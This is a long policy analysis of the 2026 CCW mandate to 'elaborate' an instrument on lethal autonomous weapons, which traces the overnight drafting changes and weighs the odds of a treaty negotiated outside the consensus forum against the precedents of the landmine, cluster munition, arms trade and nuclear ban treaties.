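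The mandate's content weakened before its legal form did. Codifying law means writing down duties that states already have, so a protocol that did only this would bind the states that joined it but require little new of them. Thursday evening's text already allowed new rules only "where necessary", in a heavily qualified sentence. A ban on weapons that target people would be new law, so under Friday's text its supporters would have had to rely on the words "where appropriate" to include it.

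Løvold wrote that nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was. The term may have come from environmental law, where a framework treaty sets general duties and later agreements add specific ones. The CCW is already a framework treaty with protocols, so a framework protocol would have added another layer and might have left the specific bans to a later agreement. Løvold counted the change to a plain "protocol" among the majority's concessions, but it looks more like a brief gain for the majority, which had asked for a protocol.

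The 2 a.m. text was weaker on legal form than any earlier text but stronger on content than Friday's, because it mentioned prohibitions again. Supporters may have accepted an open legal form in exchange for that. If so, they lost that gain within 90 minutes. Russia refused to let the mandate describe the instrument in these terms, although the CCW's own full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons".

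Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions that would allow "negotiations" of any kind. Løvold reports that delegates called this a "two-level game", a term from the political scientist Robert Putnam. Negotiators often get better terms if they can plausibly say that their government will accept nothing more. The claim may also have been true. At 2 a.m. in Geneva it was 4 a.m. in Moscow, a bad time to ask for new instructions. Either way, the other delegations had to choose between Russia's wording and no mandate.

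### Whether "elaborate" is weaker than "negotiate"

In UN usage, to "elaborate" a treaty often means to draft one. Russia itself sponsored a 2019 General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention in 2024. Such a mandate does not guarantee a treaty, though. In 2014 the Human Rights Council told a working group to "elaborate" a binding instrument on business and human rights, and the group was still working on it ten years later.

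In both of those mandates the noun settled the legal form, because states had asked for a convention or a legally binding instrument. The CCW's new mandate calls for neither. Supporters therefore probably lost more when "protocol" became "instrument" than when the verb changed, although the dispute over the verb kept delegates up until 3.30 a.m. Still, Russia cared enough about "negotiate" to hold out against it, and in 2027 it can say that it never agreed to a negotiation.

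A mandate to work on an "instrument" can still lead to a binding treaty. In late 2002 the CCW's parties told a group to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, and a year later they adopted the result as Protocol V, which is legally binding. But that mandate used the word "negotiate", and by the end of the talks no party was determined to keep the result voluntary.

### How far other reports support this account

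The first and last versions are easy to confirm. Schialer's draft is a published UN document. The Guardian quoted the adopted text as asking countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, and attributed the failure to Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny. The Associated Press also quoted "elaborate" and gave 2028 as the date. The reported times are consistent too. NPR reported that negotiators announced the deal at 4.30 a.m., and the Guardian reported that the talks ended just before 5.

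A Reuters report from Friday evening, published in The Straits Times as *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), partly supports Løvold's account. It quotes a draft asking states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", which matches the end of the text that Løvold saw. But Reuters described the draft as a non-binding deal, whereas a "framework protocol" would presumably have been binding. Reuters may have seen a different version, or its reporter may have concluded that binding rules had been put off to a later stage. Løvold is the only source for the exact wording of the overnight drafts.

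Løvold's explanation for the changes is less certain than their sequence. Løvold describes the United States and Russia "chipping away" at the text while the majority made concessions to bring them on board. Politico's reporting, which Stanciuc (2026) relayed in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, suggests that more governments were involved. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also opposed binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document", part binding and part voluntary, very close to the wording that appeared on Friday night. Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. According to EconoTimes, the EU as a whole wanted an "ambitious negotiating mandate" but left the legal form open.

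So fewer states were committed to the word "protocol" than the counts of supporters suggest. France and Germany may have wanted wording that the United States could accept, or they may have preferred that wording themselves. Either way, Russia and the United States did not face a majority that was united on legal form.

The evidence about the last 90 minutes suggests that Russia was the main objector. Reuters saw Russia take the floor repeatedly on Friday with objections and small amendments, and Løvold names only Russia as objecting to the 2 a.m. text. That text said "negotiate" but left the legal form open. It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted it, because while Russia objected, the United States did not have to state its position. However, a Swissinfo report that Ziegler (2026) excerpted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* named the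 United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

### What the parties adopted

In the final report, the parties told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group has to produce the text and recommend its legal form. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, according to Politico. The group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and the parties are due to decide on the result by 2028.

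This is a small advance on the group's earlier mandates. The 2021 mandate, reprinted in UN (2022), called only for "possible measures". The 2023 mandate called for a set of elements, which *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing to other governments by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, describes as a "carefully crafted formula". A set of elements can be a list of points that states might later use, whereas an instrument has to be a complete document that they could adopt. The group also now has to address legal form, which it had to leave open under its 2023 mandate.

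Its two sessions in 2027 give the group ten working days, as many as it had in 2022 under a mandate that Stop Killer Robots criticised at the time as "ambiguous". Schialer proposed 15 days and the seven countries proposed 25. If the group gets another ten days in 2028, it will have 20 in total, two thirds of the 30 Schialer proposed over two years. It will also have to spend some of that time arguing about legal form, which Schialer's text would have settled at the start.

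### Where one state can still object

Before the CCW could adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons, the parties would have to take the following decisions, and one state could block any of them.

1. **Opening each session.** The group needs a chair and an agenda. Even an appointment can come with conditions. The Ugandan president of the 2025 annual meeting said his nomination rested on the understanding that the meeting would be shortened, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.
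2. **The text.** The words "by consensus" in the mandate apply to the instrument itself, so a state can hold up a single paragraph or insist on a weaker one.
3. **The legal form.** A state that accepts every paragraph can still refuse to recommend a protocol. The group might then list several options and leave the choice to the parties.
4. **The group's report.** The group adopts its reports by consensus, and without one the parties would have no agreed text to consider.
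5. **The 2027 annual meeting.** The parties will again have to confirm an agenda and rules of procedure. They will probably also have to approve dates and money for 2028, because the draft final report that EconoTimes described gave estimated costs for 2027.
6. **The 2028 meeting.** The same draft put autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda, which the parties must first adopt. They must then agree on the instrument and on its legal force.
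7. **Any extension.** If the group runs out of time, it needs a new mandate, and the bargaining of November 2026 starts again.

The parties would not have to wait for the next Review Conference, due around 2031, to adopt a sixth protocol. They adopted Protocol V at an ordinary annual meeting, so they could adopt a sixth at the 2028 meeting. After adoption, no state could stop the protocol from entering into force once 20 had consented to it.

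States are most likely to disagree about the legal form. An opponent of binding rules could help write a fairly detailed text in 2027, assuming it would be voluntary, and then refuse to make it a protocol. Supporters of binding rules would be tempted to accept a vague text in the hope of making it binding. If each side waits to learn the text's legal form before committing to its content, ten days will not be nearly enough.

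### Why no supporter blocked the text

Any of the roughly 100 governments that wanted more could have objected on Saturday morning. Løvold reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had called any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol, or left the outcome open, "a meaningless waste of resources". The adopted mandate was of that kind. Four of the seven countries behind the one-year proposal, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, nevertheless softened their positions in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing.

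Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had told reporters much the same on Friday. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," he said, adding that failing to reach a deal would be "terrible for the world".

Without a new mandate, the expert group would have lapsed and held no sessions in 2027. Its 2023 mandate ended with its report to the Review Conference, as Stop Killer Robots had noted in August. The September text would have stayed on record, but no CCW body would have been responsible for developing it. An ordinary annual meeting could have given the group a new mandate, as one did in 2023. But that decision would also have required consensus, and supporters would have faced the same opponents a year later with no process under way.

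The threat of a lapse should also have put some pressure on the other side. In September the United States had asked for a mandate lasting several years, and Russia was willing to continue the group as a forum for discussion. Both had reason to keep the subject in a body where they have a veto. A supporter that refused any mandate except one to negotiate would have put that arrangement at risk, provided the two governments believed that supporters would then start work elsewhere. By November no government had publicly offered to host such talks with a date and a list of participants, so the threat was weak.

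As in September, a supporter that blocked the text would also have taken the blame for ending the talks. Even if every supporter had preferred no mandate to a weak one, each would have wanted a different supporter to block the text.

Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose blocking the text is worth *b* to each of *n* supporters, and a supporter who objects loses *c* through blame, where *c* is less than *b*. If each supporter stays silent with the same probability *q*, objecting is worth *b* − *c* and staying silent is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). The two are equal when *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, so the chance that nobody objects is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). If *c* is half of *b*, that chance is 25% with two supporters and almost 50% with 98. A larger majority therefore makes it less likely that anyone in it will use the veto.

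The model probably overestimates how much supporters wanted to block. Meyer's remarks suggest that Brazil, at least, preferred a weak mandate to none, in which case it had no reason to object even if nobody would have blamed it. Other governments may have wanted to protect the CCW itself, which a total collapse would have damaged more than a weak result did. Belgium had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the convention, and Pakistan told the conference on Tuesday that the decision would make or break its credibility.

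The majority's choice was reasonable if the mandate does not weaken its position outside the CCW. But hesitant governments can now say that a process is under way and they would rather wait for its result in 2028. Supporters who want to start separate talks will have to persuade these governments that the CCW has failed, soon after agreeing to continue working there.

### Progress or delay

Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement", and the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called it "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". The ministry said that states had agreed to begin drafting an instrument, which is a fair reading of "elaborate". Negotiators told NPR that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still work. All of them had a stake in the result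 because they had organised the talks or taken part in them.

The ICRC, which had wanted binding rules drafted within a year, repeated its call for a treaty. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions was a "moral red line" and that better technology could not solve the problem. The process may produce only optional guidelines, which would not address that concern even if they came quickly.

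Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and one campaigner told NPR it was a "nothing burger". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News. Fihn and Løvold represent the same organisation, so their criticisms are not independent. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, said states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". This goes too far, because the group has to produce a text. But it can only agree on that text by consensus, so Tegmark may prove right in practice.

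The harm from two more years of delay depends on how fast the weapons spread. Anna Hehir, who works on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, told NPR that autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. If so, a rule adopted in 2028 would have to take weapons away from armies that already rely on them. NPR overstates the problem when it concludes that the weapons will "remain unregulated" in the meantime, because the general law of war still applies to them.

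In October, Løvold had predicted that the United States and Russia would push for voluntary measures, a veto over decisions, and no firm deadline. They secured the veto in writing, but the mandate leaves open whether the measures will be voluntary. The United States had asked for five years, and the mandate gives the group two. The shorter deadline is the supporters' clearest gain, but nothing happens automatically if the group misses it. When the group failed to agree on a substantive report in 2021, the parties gave it another mandate.

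## Weapons treaties that were made after consensus talks failed

The CCW Review Conferences that ended in May 1996 and November 2006 also produced much less than supporters of a ban had wanted. Each time, one government invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and they adopted a treaty within two years. States have also avoided consensus rules by working through the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and convened the conference that adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017.

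### Landmines, 1996 to 1997

In 1993 France called for a review of the CCW as concern grew about anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. The mines were killing and maiming civilians in Afghanistan, Angola, Cambodia and elsewhere. On 3 May 1996 the parties adopted an amended mines protocol, which put tighter limits on how armies could use and transfer the mines but did not ban them. More than 40 states already wanted a ban, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998), a history by Maslen and Herby, two ICRC officials who attended the final negotiations.

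As the conference closed, the Canadian delegation announced a meeting of states that favoured a ban on anti-personnel mines, which took place in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. In his closing speech there, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked all governments to come back before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The delegates had not expected this. Only about 50 governments had publicly supported a ban, and many diplomats thought the amended protocol was the strictest agreement possible at the time.

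The talks that followed, which diplomats called the Ottawa process, took place at conferences that willing governments hosted outside the UN. Austria had brought a draft treaty to Ottawa, and it sent the draft to governments worldwide in November. Delegates discussed it in Vienna and Bonn. In Brussels in June 1997, 97 of the 156 states present signed a declaration in favour of a complete ban. Only states that supported the declaration could vote at the final conference in Oslo that September, but others could attend as observers.

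In Oslo, a two-thirds majority could decide any question on which delegates could not reach consensus. They never used this rule, but it still changed the bargaining. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and another for weapons that combined anti-personnel mines with other kinds of mines. In the CCW it could have withheld its consent until it got them, but in Oslo it needed the support of two thirds of the participants. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that the African states, which made up about a third of the participants, held out for an immediate ban without exceptions.

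The conference adopted the Mine Ban Convention on 18 September 1997, less than a year after Axworthy's speech. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join. The treaty had 162 members by August 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Ottawa Treaty*. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left.

On 10 December 1996, the General Assembly voted 155 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to conclude a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, according to Casey-Maslen's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* (2010), a legal history for the UN. Six months later, only 97 states signed the Brussels declaration. The United States had voted for the resolution but never joined the treaty. Support for resolution L.37, which received 163 votes, could shrink similarly if its supporters asked governments to commit to a treaty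 without Russia and the United States.

### Cluster munitions, 2006 to 2008

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters many smaller explosives over a wide area. Some fail to explode and can kill people years later. Israel used large numbers of cluster munitions in Lebanon in the summer of 2006, a few months before the CCW's Third Review Conference. Six states proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement, and 27 supported it. Australia, Britain, China, India, Japan, Pakistan, Russia and the United States refused, according to campaign groups cited in Fox News' *Norway Leads Move to Ban Cluster Bombs Despite Objections of U.S.*

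On 17 November 2006 the parties instead agreed to hold an expert meeting on how humanitarian law applied to such munitions. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (2008) reports that the conference's president, the French ambassador François Rivasseau, said this would seem very audacious to governments that wanted no decisions and very disappointing to those that wanted negotiations. He also pointed out that the mandate allowed experts to consider any proposal, including one to negotiate. His remarks would apply almost as well to the mandate of November 2026.

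On the last day of the conference, Norway offered to host talks in Oslo on a ban on cluster munitions, without waiting for the results of the expert meeting. The American delegate was "disappointed" and said the United States would pursue an instrument only within the CCW. Britain regretted that some states had given up on the CCW before the discussions had ended. But Norway could expect other states to join the talks, because 25 had signed a declaration calling for an agreement on cluster munitions. The weak mandate of 2006 did not prevent a separate process, which suggests that the mandate of 2026 need not prevent one either.

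In Oslo in February 2007, 46 of the 49 states present committed to concluding a treaty on cluster munitions by the end of 2008. Japan, Poland and Romania did not, according to Swissinfo's *Ban on cluster munitions moves one step closer*. Conferences followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. After each one, Norway and its closest partners revised the draft themselves instead of adding every objection to the text in square brackets, so a state that disliked a sentence had to persuade others to change it.

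The final conference met in Dublin from 19 to 30 May 2008. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* (2008) lists 107 participating states and 20 observers. Participating states had to endorse the Wellington declaration, which set the aim of banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Delegates had to seek general agreement first, but if they failed, a two-thirds majority could decide matters of substance. A simple majority could decide procedure or overrule the president, and two thirds could change the rules. These rules prevented any single state from holding up the agenda the way Russia did in Geneva in 2026.

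The conference adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 30 May without a vote, about 18 months after Norway's offer. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel did not attend, even as observers. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) says that more than half of the world's stockpilers took part in the process, but Arms Control Association's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty* notes that the states that held most of the weapons stayed away.

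Australia, Britain and Japan, which campaigners had listed among the opponents in 2006, all took part in Dublin and later joined the treaty. American allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026, but the earlier change of position is encouraging for supporters of a treaty. A government that resists negotiations in the CCW may still prefer to help write a treaty that will exist anyway.

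### The protocol that supporters blocked in 2011

In 2007 the United States reversed its position and asked for CCW negotiations on cluster munitions. Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW* describes this as a reaction to the talks Norway had started outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban had been unable to get such an offer while they worked within the CCW, and by the time it came they wanted something stronger.

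The CCW talks on cluster munitions produced a draft protocol that would have banned those made before 1980 and regulated newer ones. The Fourth Review Conference considered the draft in November 2011, more than a year after the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions had entered into force.

France had joined the ban but also supported the protocol. Its ambassador, Eric Danon, argued that the main users and producers would not join the ban soon, and that the protocol would affect four to five times as many stockpiled munitions as the ban alone. He also argued that regulating a weapon does not make it respectable, just as a limit on gas emissions does not legitimise pollution below the limit.

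Opponents thought the draft would do this. It allowed states to keep making and using munitions that members of the convention had agreed to ban because of the harm they caused. An army that used them could have cited a recent UN-sponsored agreement in its defence.

On the final afternoon, 25 November, the United States proposed deleting several references to use, so that the protocol would not appear to authorise it. The meeting paused for 50 minutes to consider this. Costa Rica then said, on behalf of 50 states, that there was no consensus on the text. The president still asked whether any party opposed it. Honduras said it was surprised by the question, since 50 countries had just answered it. Nigeria's observer said that, in a less enlightened setting, the question might sound like a challenge to any country willing to oppose the United States. The president then dropped the protocol,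 according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011).

Poland complained about the "obstructionism" of 50 states that it said were not even a majority. They were indeed a minority of the CCW's 114 parties at the time, but under the consensus rule a single state could have blocked agreement. Cuba regretted the outcome but accepted that the rules required consensus. Most of the 50 had signed or joined the ban, and they used the same veto that had led them to negotiate outside the CCW five years earlier.

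The veto was more useful in 2011 to members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions than it was in 2026 to supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty. If the proposed CCW protocol on cluster munitions failed, the members still had a complete ban among themselves. A supporter that blocked the weak mandate in November 2026 would have been left with existing law and no talks. Because 50 states objected together in 2011, they also avoided leaving a single state to take all the blame. A separate treaty can therefore strengthen its members' position inside the CCW once it exists.

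Rejecting the protocol may have harmed people living near old stockpiles. If Danon's estimate was right, the protocol would have required the destruction of far more munitions than the ban had reached. Members of the ban disagreed about whether destroying more munitions justified a weaker standard. Switzerland wanted a protocol to supplement the ban but could not support one this weak. Ireland's government told the Oireachtas (2012), the Irish parliament, that it had been willing to negotiate a text compatible with the convention.

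### The arms trade, 2012 to 2013

The Arms Trade Treaty sets common standards for international sales of conventional weapons. For example, exporters must refuse a sale if they know the weapons would be used for genocide or attacks on civilians. Countries negotiated the treaty at UN conferences in New York, not in the CCW, but those conferences also made decisions by consensus.

Consensus talks on the Arms Trade Treaty failed twice. In July 2012 the United States and several other governments prevented agreement by asking for more time, according to Oxfam's *UN Diplomats agree to conclude Arms Trade Treaty negotiations in 2013* (2012). On 24 December the General Assembly voted 133 to none, with 17 abstentions, to hold a final conference from 18 to 28 March 2013, as UN General Assembly's *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2012) records. The Assembly kept the consensus rule, but it also asked the conference's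 president to report back as soon as possible after 28 March, as the legal blog Arms Control Law (2013) pointed out before the conference. If consensus failed again, the Assembly would soon be able to vote on the text.

Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013. Costa Rica then introduced a resolution in the UN General Assembly to adopt the text, speaking also for Argentina, Australia, Finland, Japan, Kenya and Britain, which had promoted the treaty with it since 2006. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 2 April, five days after the conference ended, by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

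The only votes against the treaty came from the three states that had blocked consensus. According to *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say 'Yes' to Arms Trade*, a United Nations press release from the day of the vote, Iran objected that the treaty did not ban transfers to foreign occupiers, and Syria objected that it did not ban supplies to armed groups. North Korea objected to letting exporters judge their customers' human rights records. None of the three has joined. Russia, India and China abstained, and of these only China has joined, in 2020. The United States voted in favour and signed the treaty but never ratified it.

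The treaty took much longer than five days to produce, because governments had already spent years on the text. They had also written it to satisfy everyone, and several states that abstained complained that it favoured exporters. A vote can therefore get a draft adopted at the last moment, but the draft still contains the concessions that delegates made to potential objectors. This matters for autonomous weapons because the expert group has already removed several safeguards from its draft to obtain consensus.

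The states that objected to the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 were fairly isolated, and the United States supported it. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by vote, as it had done with the nuclear test ban treaty in September 1996 after India blocked that treaty in the Conference on Disarmament. The test ban treaty has never entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, including India. Supporters who adopt a treaty by vote therefore also have to make sure that its opponents cannot keep it from taking effect.

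### Nuclear weapons, 2013 to 2017

The Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the nuclear test ban, has not concluded a treaty since 1996. In August 1998 it agreed to negotiate a treaty on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons, but the talks soon ended. The 2015 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without agreement.

Norway, Mexico and Austria took the first steps toward a ban on nuclear weapons by hosting three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people and the environment. Survivors testified at the conferences, and the hosts did not initially propose a treaty. Human Rights Watch reports that 127 states endorsed a pledge that came out of the last conference. In 2015, 138 members of the General Assembly voted to set up a working group, which recommended negotiating a ban. The First Committee approved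 a negotiating conference in October 2016 with 123 votes in favour, and the full Assembly confirmed it on 23 December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions.

The conference met in New York for a week in March 2017 and about three weeks in June and July, and could decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote. On 7 July it adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. Under consensus the Netherlands could have blocked the treaty alone, so this is the only one of the four cases in which a negotiating conference needed its voting rule to adopt a treaty.

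The treaty was adopted just over six months after the Assembly's decision. The nuclear-armed states and most of their allies did not take part. Human Rights Watch attributes the short negotiation partly to their absence, because the remaining delegations mostly agreed about what they wanted. Their absence also meant that no state with nuclear weapons had accepted the rules.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably attract more countries that own the weapons than the 2017 nuclear ban did, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while dozens could buy or build drones that choose their own targets. But if Russia, the United States and most American allies stayed away, the talks could resemble the 2017 nuclear talks more than the talks on mines.

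### The four cases compared

The times in the table run from the public step that moved each subject out of the blocked forum to the adoption of its treaty. For mines, that step was Axworthy's appeal; for cluster munitions, Norway's offer; for the arms trade, the end of the failed conference; and for nuclear weapons, the Assembly's decision to convene talks.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Arms trade | Nuclear weapons |
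|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result under consensus | A weak protocol, May 1996 | More discussion, November 2006 | No agreement, July 2012 and March 2013 | No treaty from the Conference on Disarmament after 1996 |
| Who moved first | Canada | Norway | Costa Rica and six partners | Norway, Mexico and Austria |
| New forum | Independent conferences | Independent conferences | General Assembly | Conference convened by the Assembly |
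| Voting rule | Two thirds, never used | Two thirds, never used | Assembly vote, 154–3–23 | Two thirds, 122–1–1 |
| Adopted | 18 September 1997 | 30 May 2008 | 2 April 2013 | 7 July 2017 |
| Time | 11 months | 18 months | 5 days | 6 months |
| Main absentees | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | The same five and Israel | Russia, India; United States has not ratified | All nuclear-armed states |

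The independent conferences also let a state vote and participate fully only if it endorsed the aim of a ban, which kept out governments that wanted only to weaken the text. The General Assembly cannot set such a condition, because all its members may vote and attend the conferences it convenes. The nuclear powers stayed away in 2017, but Russia and the United States might well attend Assembly talks on autonomous weapons and try to change the text. They would need votes to do so.

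### A treaty that nobody started

Human Rights Watch attributes the success of the mine, cluster munition and nuclear weapons treaties to a common purpose, voting, short deadlines and the participation of many states and outside groups. This explanation is plausible, but Human Rights Watch wrote its report to persuade governments to negotiate an autonomous weapons treaty outside the CCW, and it studied only cases that ended in a treaty. Other campaigns may have had most of the same advantages and still failed.

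After five years of work, the 2006 Review Conference also failed to agree a protocol on anti-vehicle mines, which can destroy an ambulance or an aid lorry as easily as a tank. More than 20 states declared that they would follow the main proposed limits as national policy, nearly as many as the 25 that backed the declaration on cluster munitions. But no government offered to host separate talks, and there is still no separate treaty on anti-vehicle mines.

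Cluster munitions had also just caused an emergency in Lebanon, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having a host. The cases also differed because the United States had been one of the first to propose the protocol on anti-vehicle mines and wanted to keep trying in the CCW. Even so, the two cases suggest that having a government willing to issue invitations mattered more than the number of supporters.

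### Whether autonomous weapons meet the conditions

More states support a treaty on autonomous weapons than supported the treaties on mines and cluster munitions before those negotiations began. About 50 governments supported a ban on mines when Axworthy spoke, and 27 backed negotiations on cluster munitions shortly before Norway made its offer. By 2026, 70 CCW parties had endorsed negotiations on autonomous weapons based on the expert group's text, and 130 states had expressed general support for a binding instrument. However, many of these states may be willing to negotiate only if Russia and the United States take part, whereas Canada and Norway were willing to proceed without them.

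Separate talks still had no lead government after the November 2026 conference. Canada and Norway had announced their meetings before the disappointing Review Conferences broke up, when delegates were still together and frustrated. In 2026, no government had publicly offered to host separate talks by the time the conference met. Løvold reported that a few days before it opened, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the mine and cluster munition treaties. In principle, one foreign minister could make the offer in a speech.

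The prospects for a core group are much better. In October 2026, seven countries proposed that the CCW negotiate a protocol within a year, and all of them except Panama had helped lead earlier treaties. Austria, Ireland and Mexico belonged to the core groups for the treaties on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Belgium had worked on mines, New Zealand on cluster munitions and Brazil on nuclear weapons. These governments know how to draft a treaty and recruit participants outside a consensus forum. But four of them softened their demands on the last night in Geneva, and none of the seven is African, although African votes kept the American exceptions out of the mine treaty. South Africa, which worked on both the mine and nuclear bans, could fill part of that gap.

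The CCW's new mandate has a deadline of 2028, but the parties can extend it by consensus or let it pass. The short deadlines for the mine and cluster munitions treaties worked because the governments that set them were prepared to finish without the opponents. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty have not set such a deadline, but they could probably meet one. They could start from the expert group's elements, much as Austria's first draft of the mine treaty borrowed from the CCW talks that had just failed, and the seven countries thought that a year of negotiations would be enough.

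A clear definition matters less at the start of talks than one might expect. The cluster munition talks began with the aim of banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm", without settling which ones did. In Dublin, delegates were still submitting proposals on the definitions article, about 20 in two weeks. The nuclear treaty does not define a nuclear weapon. The existing CCW definition of an anti-personnel mine also caused a dispute, because it covered only mines "primarily" designed to explode near a person. The mine treaty's negotiators deleted the word so that an army could not keep such a mine by claiming that it had another main purpose. The CCW expert group settled a similar question in September 2026 when it rejected wording based on a system's main function.

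Autonomous weapons have about as good a starting definition as cluster munitions had in 2007, but a treaty on them would be harder to enforce. A soldier can recognise a mine or an unexploded bomblet, and a state can destroy its stocks and let others count them, but whether a drone is autonomous may depend on its software. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions also treats some autonomy as an advantage. It exempts certain munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, but only if each submunition can detect and attack a single target, because the negotiators thought such weapons would do less damage to civilians. Supporters of new rules would need to explain why a sensor that helped make a weapon acceptable in 2008 now needs stricter control.

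Autonomous weapons differ most from the weapons covered by the earlier treaties in the evidence of civilian harm. Mine survivors lobbied negotiators in Oslo, and survivors of cluster munitions took part in the process that Norway began. During the 2006 Review Conference, the charity Handicap International cited its study of casualties in 24 countries and territories. Survivors of the 1945 bombings and of nuclear tests spoke at the nuclear conferences. This evidence made it hard for governments to argue that existing law was working.

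Campaigners against autonomous weapons have argued mainly from principle and from the risk of future harm. For example, a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic assesses the weapons against six principles of human rights law, according to Common Dreams. In August 2026, the UN still described their use in battle as unconfirmed. Even if an autonomous drone has already killed civilians, investigators may be unable to tell whether the drone or a distant operator chose the target, so evidence could remain scarce as the weapons spread.

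States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before the weapons had victims, but they did so by consensus, when no major power was determined to keep such lasers. The four treaties that states adopted outside a consensus forum all began after the weapons had victims, so states that negotiated an autonomous weapons treaty outside one would be attempting something new.

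## Whether a treaty without the main military powers changes their behaviour

The main objection to negotiating a treaty outside the CCW is that it would not bind the major military powers. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly refuse to join, and China and India might too. These governments could not veto a treaty in a forum that votes, but they could go on developing autonomous weapons. Many of the countries that did join would have small programmes or none.

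Supporters reply that weapons treaties also influence governments that never join them. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are the best test, because all five of those countries stayed out of both and campaigners report every year on who uses, makes and sells the weapons. The record only partly supports the claim. Some non-members showed restraint while the weapons were of little use to them, but much of that restraint has disappeared since 2022.

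### How a treaty could reach outsiders

| Mechanism | How it would work | What evidence would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma | Using the weapon embarrasses even a government that may legally use it | Outsiders give up the banned weapon but keep using similar legal ones, or deny using it |
| Pressure from allies | Members refuse to store or carry the weapon, or to fight beside forces that use it | An outsider withdraws or holds back weapons after an ally objects |
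| Investment and transfer bans | Banks in member states stop funding manufacturers, and members stop trading in the weapon | Manufacturers in outside states close production lines and blame lost finance or orders |
| Supply chains | Firms in member states stop selling parts | Outsiders redesign the weapon, pay more for it or run short |
| Reference point | Courts and military lawyers adopt the treaty's standard | An outsider's manual or courts apply a rule that comes only from the treaty |

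Restraint by a state that has not joined the treaty is not enough to show that any of these worked. The state may have had no use for the weapon, or the public campaign that produced the treaty may have changed the state's policy directly.

### Stigma and the American record on mines

The United States is the most promising example of stigma influencing a country that has not joined a treaty. According to Amnesty International USA, it had not used anti-personnel mines since 1991, apart from a single munition in 2002, had not exported them since 1992 and had not produced them since 1997. The group wrote this after the first Trump administration loosened the rules on these mines in January 2020.

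The last large-scale use and the export ban both came before states adopted the treaty in September 1997, so the treaty probably didn't start the restraint, though it could have helped to keep it in place. But American forces also seem to have stopped using anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows. Photographs from southern Iran in March 2026 showed American anti-tank mines scattered across a residential area, and a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said this was apparently the first American use of landmines in more than two decades. If stigma had been the main cause of the restraint, the United States would probably have kept using the type the treaty allows. It probably had little need for either type while it was fighting insurgents. The comparison is imperfect because the aircraft system that drops these mines can carry both types, so reluctance to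 use one may have discouraged use of the other.

Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) is too generous in claiming that even the major holdouts largely avoided anti-personnel mines for years. Russia used them in Chechnya after 1999, and India and Pakistan laid large numbers along their border in 2001 and 2002, when they seemed close to war.

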